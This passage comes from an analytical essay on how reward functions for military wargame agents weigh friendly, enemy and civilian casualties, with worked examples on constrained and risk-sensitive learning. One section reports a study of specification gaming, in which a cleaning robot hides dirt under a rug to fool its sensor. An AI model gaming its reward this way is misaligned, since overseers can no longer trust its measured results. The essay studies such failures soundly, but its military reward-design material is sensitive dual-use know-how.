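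Designers rarely say which of these they had in mind. Neither the Army's researchers nor Cannon and Goericke, who doubled the penalty for Blue's losses, presented the casualty weight as an estimate of what a unit is worth.

### How officers state the trade

US officers discuss losses and results as risk to force and risk to mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023), in a manual they have since replaced, defined both terms more broadly than people do when discussing a single battle. Risk to mission covers events that harm current or future military objectives, and risk to force covers harm to "the provision and sustainment of sufficient military resources".

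Heavy losses in an attack fall at least partly under risk to mission, where the manual puts the danger of failing to reach objectives "while protecting the force from unacceptable losses". An operation that reaches its objectives with too many losses therefore counts as a kind of failure. Risk to force is mainly about whether the services can keep producing ready units, over periods that run from the next few months to fifteen years ahead. A casualty weight in a 20-turn game has to represent both concerns.

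Officers judge probability and consequence on four levels each, then grade military risk as Low, Moderate, Significant or High. The grade is High if mission failure is very likely, or if there are no forces to meet a critical requirement. It is Moderate if the force will probably achieve most but not all of its objectives, or if there are forces somewhere in the world to meet most requirements.

The grades have an order but no defined distances between them, so they don't convert into points. Suppose one plan carries Moderate risk to both mission and force, and another carries Low risk to mission and Significant risk to force. If the four grades count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, with lower totals better, the plans tie at 4. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first plan is better, with a total of 4 against 5. If they count as 1, 3, 4 and 5, the second is better, with 5 against 6. All three scales keep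 the grades in the right order, and the definitions give no reason to prefer one of them. When the Joint Staff combined grades from different commands, it used weighted medians, which depend only on the order, and senior officers then met to settle the result.

A grade also does not determine whether anyone should take the risk. The Secretary of Defense decides whether to accept, avoid, reduce or shift the nation's overall military risk. At lower levels, the authority to accept a risk depends on rank. The Mobility Forum's *Integrating Risk and Readiness Campaign, Phase Two* (2025) includes a sample policy for US Air Force units in which the supervisor of an activity may accept Low risk, a division chief Medium, a staff director High, and only the commander Extremely High. The sample covers everyday activities, not combat, but it shows the principle that larger risks need the consent of someone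 more senior.

A trained agent acts without referring decisions to anyone, so whoever sets the casualty weight accepts in advance every risk that the weight makes worthwhile, including those that a supervisor would have had to refer to the commander.

### Dollars per life saved

Economists have tried to put a monetary value on soldiers' lives, usually to decide how much to spend on protecting them. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, examined two programmes that replaced Army trucks. The first replaced light vehicles costing about $50,000 each with better protected medium ones at $170,000. The second replaced about 9,000 of the medium vehicles with heavily armoured ones at $600,000 each. Press accounts identify the heavy type as the MRAP, a truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below.

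Rohlfs and Sullivan followed 424 units, mostly battalions, in one theatre of war over 71 months. They related each unit's monthly deaths to the number of vehicles of each type it held. Deaths rose and fell with the fighting, so they also compared units in the same province in the same month to avoid mistaking a lull in the war for an effect of new vehicles.

Replacing light trucks with medium ones saved infantry lives at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million each, with the preferred estimates near the lower end. It saved few or no lives in administrative and support units. Deaths rose in armoured and cavalry units, because the new trucks led those units to use their tanks and other tracked vehicles less, and tracked vehicles protect their crews better. Heavy trucks saved hardly any more lives than medium ones.

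Rohlfs and Sullivan used a threshold of $7.5 million, a commonly cited *value of a statistical life*, to judge whether the money was well spent. Economists derive such values from the extra pay people require to accept small risks of death. If workers accept an extra $75 a year for a job that adds a one in 100,000 chance of death each year, 100,000 workers together receive $7.5 million for one expected death.

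The threshold can be restated as the number of vehicles replaced per life saved. Including transport, fuel and maintenance, a three-year deployment cost $143,000 for a light vehicle, $345,000 for a medium one and $780,000 for a heavy one. The medium type cost $202,000 more than the light type, so it met the threshold if every 37 replacements saved at least one life. In an essay that Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* quotes, Rohlfs and Sullivan claimed that every seven replacements saved one life. The heavy type cost $435,000 more than the medium type and would have had to save an additional life for every 17 vehicles.

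The office in charge of the MRAP reacted sharply to these claims, and critics disputed them in print. Rohlfs and Sullivan held that deaths had fallen because the fighting had died down, and that people had wrongly credited the MRAP. Breaking Defense (2012) describes their exchange with Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had campaigned for the trucks. They replied that their estimates barely changed with different statistical adjustments, and that they had counted all of a unit's casualties rather than casualties per attack.

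Suppose a better truck halves the deaths per attack, and its crews respond by driving through twice as many ambushes. Total deaths stay the same. The total is the better measure of lives saved, but it leaves out whatever the crews achieved on the extra journeys. Rohlfs and Sullivan acknowledge that their estimates exclude mission success and any attacks that the armour deterred, and that both programmes were probably better value if the trucks helped in those ways. Their cost per life saved gives the mission a weight of zero, the opposite of a reward function that counts ground and ignores casualties.

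They also point out that the heavy trucks arrived in a relatively safe period, and they found tentative evidence that the trucks would have been worth the money in heavier fighting. The same value per life may therefore justify different amounts of protection from month to month. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, since only Defense Department employees and contractors may request the data.

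### Why a dollar value gives no exchange rate

An exchange rate in a combat reward sets how many enemy units or how much ground would make up for a friendly loss, whereas a value of $7.5 million per life sets how much to spend to prevent one expected death.

When both sides of a trade consist of friendly lives, the dollar value of a life cancels out. Suppose each surviving enemy tank would later destroy a quarter of a friendly tank, on average. Destroying four enemy tanks then saves one friendly tank, so a designer who cares only about friendly losses should set the exchange rate at four to one. The rate stays the same whether the designer values a crew at $3 million or $30 million, because the change affects both sides equally. The rate comes from facts about the battle, as it did when Morse and Kimball's analysts estimated how many ships the Allies saved by sinking a submarine.

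Dollar values matter when lives are traded against something else. For example, a hypothetical vehicle might cost $3 million and have a crew of three. At $7.5 million per life, losing the vehicle and its crew amounts to $25.5 million. If a reward deducts 1 point for that loss and gives 10 for taking a hill, the hill is implicitly worth $255 million. Working out this figure is a useful check on whether the reward seems reasonable to its designer, but the value of a statistical life can't settle the question, because the hill's worth depends on the campaign.

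There are also reasons to doubt that the $7.5 million figure applies in combat. It is based on small risks that people accept for pay, whereas soldiers ordered into an assault may face a one in ten chance of death. At the same rate, a worker would accept that chance for $750,000, which few people would. The figure also covers only deaths, while armed forces count the wounded as casualties too, so a designer who applied $7.5 million to every casualty would be counting each wound as a death. Of the roughly 24,000 Army casualties in the theatre Rohlfs and Sullivan studied, only about one in ten was a death.

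A dollar value is most helpful for comparing one's own units with each other. Suppose the invented vehicle also has a crewless version that costs the same $3 million. By dollar value, losing the crewed version is then 8.5 times as bad. An agent must send one of the two along a mined road. The crewed vehicle has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed, and the crewless one has a 30 percent chance because it reacts more slowly. If the reward deducts 1 point for any vehicle lost, as the Army's OpSim reward did for any destroyed unit, the agent sends the crewed vehicle because its expected loss is 0.2 points rather than 0.3. If losing the crewed vehicle counts more than 1.5 times as much as losing the crewless one, the agent sends the crewless vehicle.

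Setting the crewless vehicle's weight to zero would also be wrong, because the agent would then sacrifice ten of them to raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. If taking the hill earns 10 points and losing a crewed vehicle subtracts 1, the crewless vehicle's $3 million price comes to about 0.12 points, so losing one is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The right weight may be higher than the price suggests if replacements take months to arrive, since the force will have to send people in the meantime.

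### Soldiers and civilians

Most of the combat rewards described so far have terms for friendly and enemy units, but none has a term for civilians, so a civilian's death has a weight of zero in all of them. Many of these simulators contain no civilians, but the omission still matters, because an agent that learns to fire artillery into empty towns has not been trained to behave differently when the towns have people in them.

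Adding a civilian term means deciding how much risk soldiers should take to protect civilians, and military ethicists disagree about that. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed that a state fighting terrorists should first limit harm to its own civilians, then to other uninvolved people in areas it effectively controls, then to its own soldiers, and last to uninvolved people in areas it doesn't control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that a state needs a strong reason to endanger him. In their view, the presence of a terrorist's neighbours in territory the state doesn't control isn't reason enough to send soldiers in on foot. They still accepted duties to warn civilians and to keep harm to them proportionate.

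The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009) that this order erodes the distinction between combatants and civilians, on which the rules of war rest. They argue that because soldiers carry weapons and put others in danger, they have to accept some risk to reduce the danger to people who do neither, whatever those people's nationality. If Hezbollah seized an Israeli kibbutz, for example, they think an army should take the same care whether the people inside were Israeli citizens, foreign volunteers or Lebanese villagers. They don't ask soldiers to take unlimited risks, and they don't specify how much risk is enough.

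A hypothetical example shows what each position implies for a reward function. A commander can destroy a rocket launcher in a village with an airstrike, which kills six civilians and no soldiers. Or he can send a ground force, in which case two soldiers and one civilian die. Both plans always destroy the launcher. The reward function deducts 1 point for each soldier killed and c points for each civilian killed.

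| Weight on a civilian (c) | Air strike | Ground raid | Higher-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | Air strike |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −2.25 | Air strike |
| 0.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 | Tie |
| 1 | −6 | −3 | Ground raid |

Margalit and Walzer's principle requires the designer to use the same row whoever lives in the village, but it doesn't determine which row. A designer who would send the ground force to save Israeli villagers has a c above 0.4 and must use the same c for Lebanese villagers. Designers can test whether a trained agent follows the principle by changing the civilians' nationality in the simulator and checking whether the agent's plan changes.

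Kasher and Yadlin's order is harder to express as a weight. If soldiers come strictly before civilians outside the state's control, no value of c above zero is low enough, because enough civilians would always outweigh one soldier. If c is zero, the agent ignores civilians even when protecting them would endanger nobody. To follow a strict order, the agent must first find the plans with the lowest risk to soldiers, then choose the one among them that harms the fewest civilians. Kasher and Yadlin's separate duty of proportionality would still rule out some of those plans.

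Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It does not specify how much advantage justifies a given amount of harm. Lawyers disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's own soldiers counts as part of the advantage. Attacking civilians deliberately is illegal however large the advantage.

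A weighted sum over a whole episode can't represent these rules, even with a well-chosen c. The law applies to each attack separately, but in a sum, restraint in one village can offset an excessive strike in another. And at any finite weight, a large enough gain would make a deliberate attack on civilians the highest-scoring action.

Surrender poses a similar problem. If the reward gives points for destroying enemy units but none for capturing them, the agent scores more by killing enemies who surrender. A simulator that models surrender therefore needs either a reward term for it or a rule that stops the agent from firing on those who have surrendered.

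### How much loss Red will bear

The opposing side, Red, also needs a casualty weight. Blue's weight expresses what Blue's commanders value, while Red's is a prediction of how much loss a real enemy would accept, so it can be factually wrong.

Published Red agents often have no explicit casualty weight. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained Red forces for a British defence research project to show planners how an enemy might respond to a Blue plan. In their air scenario, Red has to destroy a column of Blue armour before the column captures two bridges. Blue also has six surface-to-air missile systems and four fighters. A Red unit gains 1 point for each Blue unit it destroys, and when Red has destroyed all the armour, every surviving Red unit gains another point. The reward deducts a little at every step to encourage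 quick action, but nothing for losing an aircraft.

Survival still has some value, because dead units miss the victory point. At a 91 percent chance of winning, the trained agent's rate in tests, an aircraft that would otherwise survive gives up an expected 0.91 points by dying. If it would make no later kills, dying for one more kill is a slight gain. Early in training, when Red seldom wins, survival is worth little beyond the kills the aircraft might still make. Each unit also collects its own points, so it loses nothing when another aircraft dies unless that reduces its own chances of scoring.

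The agent nevertheless preserved its aircraft when they helped it to win. It massed its forces to limit their exposure to air defences and protected its strike aircraft. It also waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until all the aircraft meant to suppress the defences could attack together. A human user's plan won 27 percent of the time. Chance and colleagues warn that the agent's risks "may be unacceptable to a real-world Red Force commander", but argue that Blue should prepare for such high-risk plans.

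Their second scenario has an accidental casualty weight. Red defends a strip of coast with forces that include a frigate and six F-35s. Each move by a unit earns 0.5 points and each attack earns 5. A win earns 100 points, plus 1 for every step left out of 10,800. Again there is no deduction for losses, but an aircraft shot down 1,000 steps before the end misses up to 500 points for moving, five times the fixed part of the reward for winning. This implicit penalty shrinks to nothing as the battle nears its end, and it is unrelated to how much a real defender would value an F-35.

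A measure of success can also leave out Red's losses. In *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*, Ballard (2022) trained Red teams at the Naval Postgraduate School to beat a Blue team with a fixed strategy, then made some of Blue's moves random to see how well Red coped. Red won a battle if it eliminated every Blue unit, however few Red units were left. Over 304 trials of 100 battles each, Red won an average of 32 percent of battles, and in 180 trials it never won. The average ranged from 22 to 41 percent depending on the training algorithm. An officer who faced one of these Red teams in an exercise might attribute its bold or hesitant behavior to enemy doctrine when it came from the choice of algorithm.

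Giving Red the negative of Blue's reward can keep self-play from ending in a stand-off, but it also builds in an assumption about how the enemy values casualties. If Blue's losses count twice as much as Red's, Red will accept losing almost two of its own units to destroy one of Blue's. A designer who chose that weight only to make Blue careful has therefore also assumed that the enemy is reckless with its own units.

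A wrong weight misleads Blue in either direction. Suppose Blue can defend a border with a thin line or a thick one. Red gains 10 points for breaking through, and would succeed 80 percent of the time against the thin line, with three units lost, and 50 percent against the thick line, with six lost. Staying at home scores 0. These invented numbers give the following expected scores for an attack:

| Red's casualty weight | Attack on thin line | Attack on thick line | What Red does |
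|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 2 | Attacks either line |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | Attacks only the thin line |
| 3 | −1 | −13 | Never attacks |

If the real enemy's weight is 1, officers who train against a Red with a weight of 3 will learn that the thin line is enough, and the real enemy will attack it and break through four times in five. If they train against a Red with a weight of 0.5 instead, they will learn that even the thick line doesn't deter an attack, and they may give up on it and plan for a war that it would have prevented.

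Planners can't know the enemy's true weight. Past wars provide some evidence, but a government's tolerance for losses depends on what it is fighting for and may change during the war. Planners partly avoid this problem by preparing for both the enemy's most likely plan and its most dangerous one. A Red with no casualty weight can help find the most dangerous plan, which is close to what Chance and colleagues set out to do. It is a poor guide to the most likely plan, and its 91 percent win rate does not measure how likely a real enemy is to try the same attack.

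A cautious Red can be more dangerous than the most reckless one. A Red that destroys the armoured column but loses every aircraft has nothing left to fly the next day, while a more cautious one might win slightly less often but keep half its force. Chance and colleagues report Red's win rate in the air scenario but not its losses, so a planner can't tell how much of its force Red kept when it won.

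## Limits, risk measures and adjustable weights

Designers who can't defend any particular casualty weight can instead set a limit on losses, judge a policy by its worst outcomes, rank the objectives in strict order, or let the user set the weights after training. Somebody still has to decide how much loss is acceptable, but the decision takes a different form and can go wrong in different ways.

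### A cap on average losses

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps losses out of the reward and puts a limit on them instead. Training looks for the policy that does best at the mission among those whose expected losses stay within a limit d:

maximise E[mission reward] subject to E[friendly losses] ≤ d.

The commander with three plans could hold, attack deliberately (a 50 percent chance of success, losing two units) or assault (a 90 percent chance, losing three). Suppose the limit is an average loss of two units. The deliberate attack meets it exactly. Assaulting at random two times in three and holding otherwise also loses two units on average, but it succeeds 60 percent of the time, so it is the best policy under the limit. If the designer chose the limit because the force can't bear to lose three units, the limit has failed, since every assault loses three.

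The usual algorithm turns the limit into a price. It subtracts λ points for each unit of expected loss above d and searches for the λ at which the best available score is lowest. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, gives the same formula with the signs reversed:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of E[mission reward] − λ(E[losses] − d).

With 10 points for the objective and d = 2, the three plans score as follows:

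| λ | Hold (2λ) | Deliberate attack (5) | Assault (9 − λ) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The best score is lowest at λ = 3, where holding and assaulting tie. The algorithm has therefore used the cap to find a casualty weight, the multiplier λ, of 3 points per unit. This is the same value at which a fixed weight switched the commander from assaulting to holding. Raising the cap from two units to three would add 3 points, or 30 percentage points of success, and a commander can judge whether that is worth losing another unit.

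Fixing the weight at 3 would not produce the same policy, because holding, assaulting and every mixture of the two would then score equally. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) makes the related point that solving a weighted sum for one set of weights after another finds only policies that never randomise, and so misses part of the Pareto front.

### How the algorithm finds the price

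Training adjusts λ along with the policy. In the multi-agent method that *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each agent has its own multiplier, which rises when the measured cost exceeds the limit. In its simplest form the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured losses − d)),

where η sets the step size.

Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at zero and the agent always switches at once to the best plan. While λ is below 3, the agent assaults and loses one unit more than the cap allows, so λ rises by 0.1 per update and the first 30 updates all break the cap. Once λ passes 3, the agent holds and loses nothing, so λ falls by 0.2. From then on, the agent assaults in about two updates out of three. Averaged over training, this is the right mixture, but a designer who saves the network at any one moment gets an agent that always assaults or one that never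 does.

Real networks change more gradually and can settle on a mixture, but the problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes overshoot and oscillation as inherent in this kind of learning and reports many cases from its own experiments. Its remedy, taken from control engineering, is to make λ also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. Another method, Constrained Policy Optimization, restricts each update so that the cost can exceed the limit only slightly, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Violations during training harm nobody in a wargame, so only the saved policy needs to stay within the cap.

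### A cap on every battle

The deliberate attack is the best choice only if the cap applies to each battle separately. The assault always breaks that cap, which rules out both the assault and any mixture that includes it, and the deliberate attack is better than holding.

Designers can enforce such a rule outside the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers action masks, which remove forbidden actions from the agent's list, and shields, which override an unsafe choice. Both work well when losses are predictable. A strict cap would exclude the deliberate attack too if it had even a 1 percent chance of losing a third unit, and in a realistic battle holding might be the only plan left. A designer can relax the rule by allowing more than two losses in, say, 5 percent of battles, but must then justify both the loss limit and the percentage.

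A cap also does not penalize losses below the limit. Suppose the commander has a fourth plan, a probing attack that succeeds 49 percent of the time and loses no units. Under a cap of two units per battle, the deliberate attack still scores higher, so the agent loses two units to gain one percentage point of success. Adding a casualty weight above 0.05 would reverse this ranking.

A cap on average losses can allow heavy losses in some scenarios if losses in others are light. If the agent loses nothing in half the training scenarios because they are easy, a cap of two units allows it to lose four in each of the others.

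The limit could come from experienced commanders. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) learns a constraint from an expert's behaviour and sets the limit at the expert's level of violation. Applied to combat, this method would cap an agent's losses at what officers lost in recorded exercises. That limit would be sensible only in battles about as hard as those exercises.

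### Can a constraint prevent specification gaming?

Osei (2026) tests this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a simple sensor counts covered cells as clean. A robot trained only on the sensor's readings covered two cells and took no dirt to the bin.

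Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units. The paper concludes that the constraint eliminated gaming from the final policy, but it also records one remaining cost event, in which the robot picked up a unit and never delivered it. This is one of the two kinds of gaming the cost was meant to prevent.

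The method was also closer to an ordinary penalty than to a cap, because Osei fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of letting training adjust it. Discounting may explain why the robot left dirt undelivered. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes at the end. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty at least 14 steps away counts for less than 1 point. Leaving aside the shaping reward, the robot therefore gains from picking up dirt early even if it never delivers it.

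The penalty was only partly responsible for the improvement. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained robot, even though the penalty was still in place. All the trained agents worked on a single layout.

Osei's mathematical result is stronger. Every unit of dirt that improves the sensor reading is either delivered or counted as a cost, so

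sensor gain = real deliveries + cost events.

With a hard cap of K cost events per episode, real deliveries could never fall more than K short of the sensor gain. Osei proposes enforcing the cap by ending the episode or blocking actions after K events, but did not test this. This would limit the cost events involving rugs but come too late for undelivered dirt, which counts as a cost only on the last step.

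The guarantee depends on a complete list of the ways to cheat, which Osei could write because the grid has only two. A casualty cap also depends on such a list. If it counts only destroyed units, an agent can stay within the cap and still return with badly damaged units.

### Judging a plan by its worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, express it through θ(ω), the return below which a fraction ω of episodes fall. An equivalent form is

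CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α θ(ω) dω.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected return. For losses, the worst outcomes are the largest ones. Compare a plan that always loses three units with one that loses none nine times in ten and 25 otherwise:

| Share of battles counted | Steady plan, average loss | Erratic plan, average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 2.5 |
| Worst 50% | 3 | 5 |
| Worst 20% | 3 | 12.5 |
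| Worst 10% | 3 | 25 |

If both plans are equally likely to succeed, any fixed casualty weight favours the erratic plan because its mean casualties are lower. CVaR favours the steady plan whenever α is below 5/6.

The effect of a risk measure depends largely on what the designer applies it to. Most risk-sensitive algorithms apply it to the whole return, where a failed mission is also a bad outcome. At a casualty weight of 1, the assault in the three-plan example scores 7 when it succeeds and −3 when it fails. The worst tenth of its outcomes are all failures, so its CVaR at 10 percent is −3. The deliberate attack's is −2 and holding scores 0, so the agent holds. The designer wanted to prevent disastrous casualties but gets an agent that never attacks, even though the casualties in both attacks are completely predictable.

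The alternative is to keep the average for success and use CVaR only for losses:

10 × (chance of success) − w × CVaR_α(losses).

The assault's score then stays at 9 − 3w, and only plans with erratic losses score worse than before. In military terms, this separates caution about risk to force from caution about risk to mission.

### Risk-averse teams in StarCraft

Combat experiments with these measures have mostly tested whether they help agents win. *RMIX* (2021), a CVaR method for teams, lists military action among its possible uses. Shen and colleagues tested a later method, RiskQ, on battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. By default, RiskQ uses a different measure, Wang, which counts every outcome but gives bad ones more weight.

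In one battle of three units against five, teammates were made less reliable, for example by having one agent act at random half the time during tests. RiskQ had the best win rate in all three versions of this battle. It also did best in one of the harder standard scenarios, and came second in a battle of 27 marines against 30.

Shen and colleagues report win rates for these battles but not casualties. The benchmark's default reward deducts nothing for dead allies. If they kept that default in the standard battles, their agents were averse to dealing little damage and failing to win, however many allies died. Their car-following game comes closer to a test of safety because they counted crashes as well as reward. RiskQ reached zero crashes faster than the other methods.

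In another experiment, about half the agents in a team followed a different risk measure from the rest. The team did poorly whether that measure was more cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. A designer who makes scouts bold and tanks careful may therefore get a team that coordinates badly, even if each setting is sensible for its unit.

Caution about teammates can be harmful. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, describes DRIMA, a StarCraft method that treats risk from the environment and risk from other agents separately. DRIMA beat other leading methods when its agents were neutral about environmental risk and optimistic about risk from other agents. This fits the earlier analysis of joint attacks, in which an agent that expects its partner to hold back has a reason to hold back too.

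Smaller tails also take longer to learn. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that in simple problems, an agent's unavoidable shortfall during learning grows with the square root of 1/α. An agent would need about 20 times as many battles at α = 0.05 as at α = 1 to reach the same average shortfall per battle, intuitively because only one battle in 20 belongs to the tail.

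The most extreme risk measure counts only the worst possible outcome. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) calls this case Worst Path. Under it, the commander in the three-plan example would never attack, because every attack could fail with losses. Extreme risk measures also depend most on how the simulator models rare disasters, which is the part designers can check least.

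### Strict priorities

A strict priority ordering ranks the objectives and uses the second only to break ties on the first. In the three-plan example, the commander assaults if the mission comes first and holds if avoiding losses comes first, so he never chooses the deliberate attack under either order.

Under such a strict ordering, no gain in the lower objective can justify any loss in the higher one. If the mission ranks first, an agent would sacrifice 50 more units to raise the chance of success from 90 to 90.1 percent. If avoiding losses ranks first, it would give up a certain victory to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing a truck. Strict ordering suits rules that people refuse to trade against other goals, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, but almost no commander treats the loss of vehicles that way.

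Exact ties are also rare in simulation. If a policy's true success rate is 90 percent, the rate measured over 100 test battles typically varies by about three percentage points from chance. Ranking policies by a difference of 0.1 points would therefore mostly reflect noise, and the second objective would hardly ever affect the ranking.

Designers can set a slack, which is how far a plan's chance of success may fall below the highest achievable. The agent then picks the plan with the fewest losses within that limit. With a slack of 40 percentage points, any plan that succeeds at least half the time qualifies, and the agent chooses the deliberate attack, which loses two units, over the assault, which loses three. If the agent may randomise, however, it can assault five times in nine and otherwise hold, which also succeeds half the time but loses 1.67 units on average.

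Slack reintroduces trading, but only up to a fixed limit. With a slack of five points, the agent will give up all five to save one unit, but will not give up a sixth even to save a hundred.

A very large weight on one objective can imitate strict priority, but only if the designer knows the smallest difference that should matter. In a battle with at most 20 losses, the reward for success must be more than 20,000 times the casualty weight for a 0.1-percentage-point gain in the probability of success to outweigh all of them. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that linear weights cannot enforce strict priority in general.

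### Weights that the user sets after training

Instructors who train pilots may want a bold opponent for one student and a cautious one for the next. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software*, give this as a reason to let users choose an agent's priorities after training. Designers can train several policies and let the user pick one, or train a single network that takes the weights as input.

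Källström and Heintz, in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried the second approach in a simulator from a working air-combat training system. A strike aircraft flies to a target that an air defence system protects, while an escort uses a jammer to confuse the defender's radar. The reward at each step is

θ × time + (1 − θ) × safety + progress towards the target.

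The time term deducts 1 point per second. The safety term deducts points when the escort is out of position and adds points when its jammer lines up with the strike aircraft and the target. Before each of 50,000 training episodes, the software drew θ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and gave the agents its value. After training, users could set θ. The table gives average scores at three settings over 1,000 simulations. Scores closer to zero are better.

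| θ | Safety score | Time score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (cautious) | −358.1 | −396.4 |
| 0.5 | −399.5 | −349.6 |
| 0.8 (fast) | −485.1 | −339.0 |

The setting shifted behavior in the intended direction. In one example, the cautious pair lined up before entering the defender's range and took 179 seconds, while the fast pair entered first and took 141 seconds.

Raising the time weight from 0.2 to 0.5 improved the time score by 47 points and worsened the safety score by 41, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 improved time by only 11 points and worsened safety by 86. Even a user who wanted a time weight of 0.8 would have done better with the middle setting, which scores about −360 at that weight, compared with −368 for the fastest setting. This calculation leaves out the progress term, which the results don't list separately and which could close the gap. If it doesn't, the network had not learned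 the best behaviour for its fastest setting.

"Safety" here refers to formation and jamming, not survival. Källström and Heintz do not report aircraft losses, so an instructor can judge from the setting how carefully the pair will fly, but not how often the defender would shoot it down.

### Controls that do nothing or work backwards

An adjustable agent can score well in tests while ignoring the weights its user sets. De las Heras Molins and colleagues used three video games, one a team battle game, to compare agents that received the weights with agents that did not. In two of the games, including the battle game, an agent without the weights beat the adjustable one on two standard measures of how well an agent covers the possible trade-offs.

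One proposed check calculates how closely each weight's value tracks the result it is supposed to control. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always brings a better result, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that more weight always brings a worse result. In the battle game, the weight on deaths scored 0.52 and the weight on towers 0.06, so the tower weight had practically no control over its result. One weight in the game Snake scored −0.66, which means that raising it tended to make the result worse. All three weights in Tetris worked well, with scores between 0.70 and 0.87.

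Even if adjustable weights work perfectly, they can only select policies that are best under some weighted sum. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains truck-driving agents that trade safety against time and energy, and aims to learn the best policy for each set of weights. A commander using such an agent could never get the deliberate attack, because no set of weights makes it the best policy.

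### Learning the weight from a commander's choices

People who can't name a casualty weight may still know which of two outcomes they prefer. If a commander would accept three losses to take a hill but not four, and the hill is worth 10 points, the casualty weight must lie between 2.5 and 3.33. Two easy questions are enough to find this narrow range, but it includes the switch at 3, so the answers don't settle the decision the weight was meant to determine.

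Learning algorithms allow for inconsistent answers by treating choices as partly random. A common model gives the probability of choosing plan A over plan B as

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the rewards the commander implicitly assigns to the two plans. The algorithm then looks for the weight that makes the observed choices most likely.

This can fail badly for a reasonable commander. Suppose he prefers the deliberate attack to both alternatives because he can bear two losses but not three. No single weight fits both preferences, since one requires a weight above 4 and the other a weight below 2.5. With the reward for success fixed at 10, the model's best-fitting weight is about 2.3, which gives the assault the highest score. The agent would choose a plan the commander had rejected, because the model treats his objection to losing three units as random error.

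The assumption about how people choose also matters in other ways. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two assumptions. The usual one is that people prefer the recording with the higher total reward. The other is that they judge how far each recording falls short of the best possible decisions. With choices from real people, the second assumption generally led to better policies. An officer might well rate a platoon that lost three vehicles in an unavoidable ambush above one that lost two through a blunder. Under the first assumption, the algorithm would then give losses very little weight.

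Choices between guaranteed outcomes also show only how a commander ranks them, not how much worse one is than another. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) starts from this limitation. A commander who always prefers fewer losses could have a penalty that grows in proportion to losses or with their square, and only choices that involve risk can distinguish the two.

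Objectives still conflict when people are asked about each one separately. According to *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people can compare two behaviours on one objective but often struggle to rank all behaviours, and the number of questions grows with the number of objectives. In the driving study in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), people compared self-driving policies on safety, aggressiveness and other criteria. The paper's method produced a randomised mixture of policies that did better on people's overall preferences than the standard method. A mixture is acceptable for a car that makes thousands of trips, but it again leaves a commander choosing a policy at random before a single battle.

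The closest military example is *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which an algorithm learned rewards from choices between recorded flights. A program with a known scoring rule made the choices, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a consistent rule, not whether pilots or commanders follow one.

### Checks before use

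The simplest check is to retrain the agent with different weights and see where its behaviour changes, but many papers don't do this. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* sets the weights on the result, a good position and incoming threats to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in every experiment, so readers can't tell how much the tactics depend on these weights.

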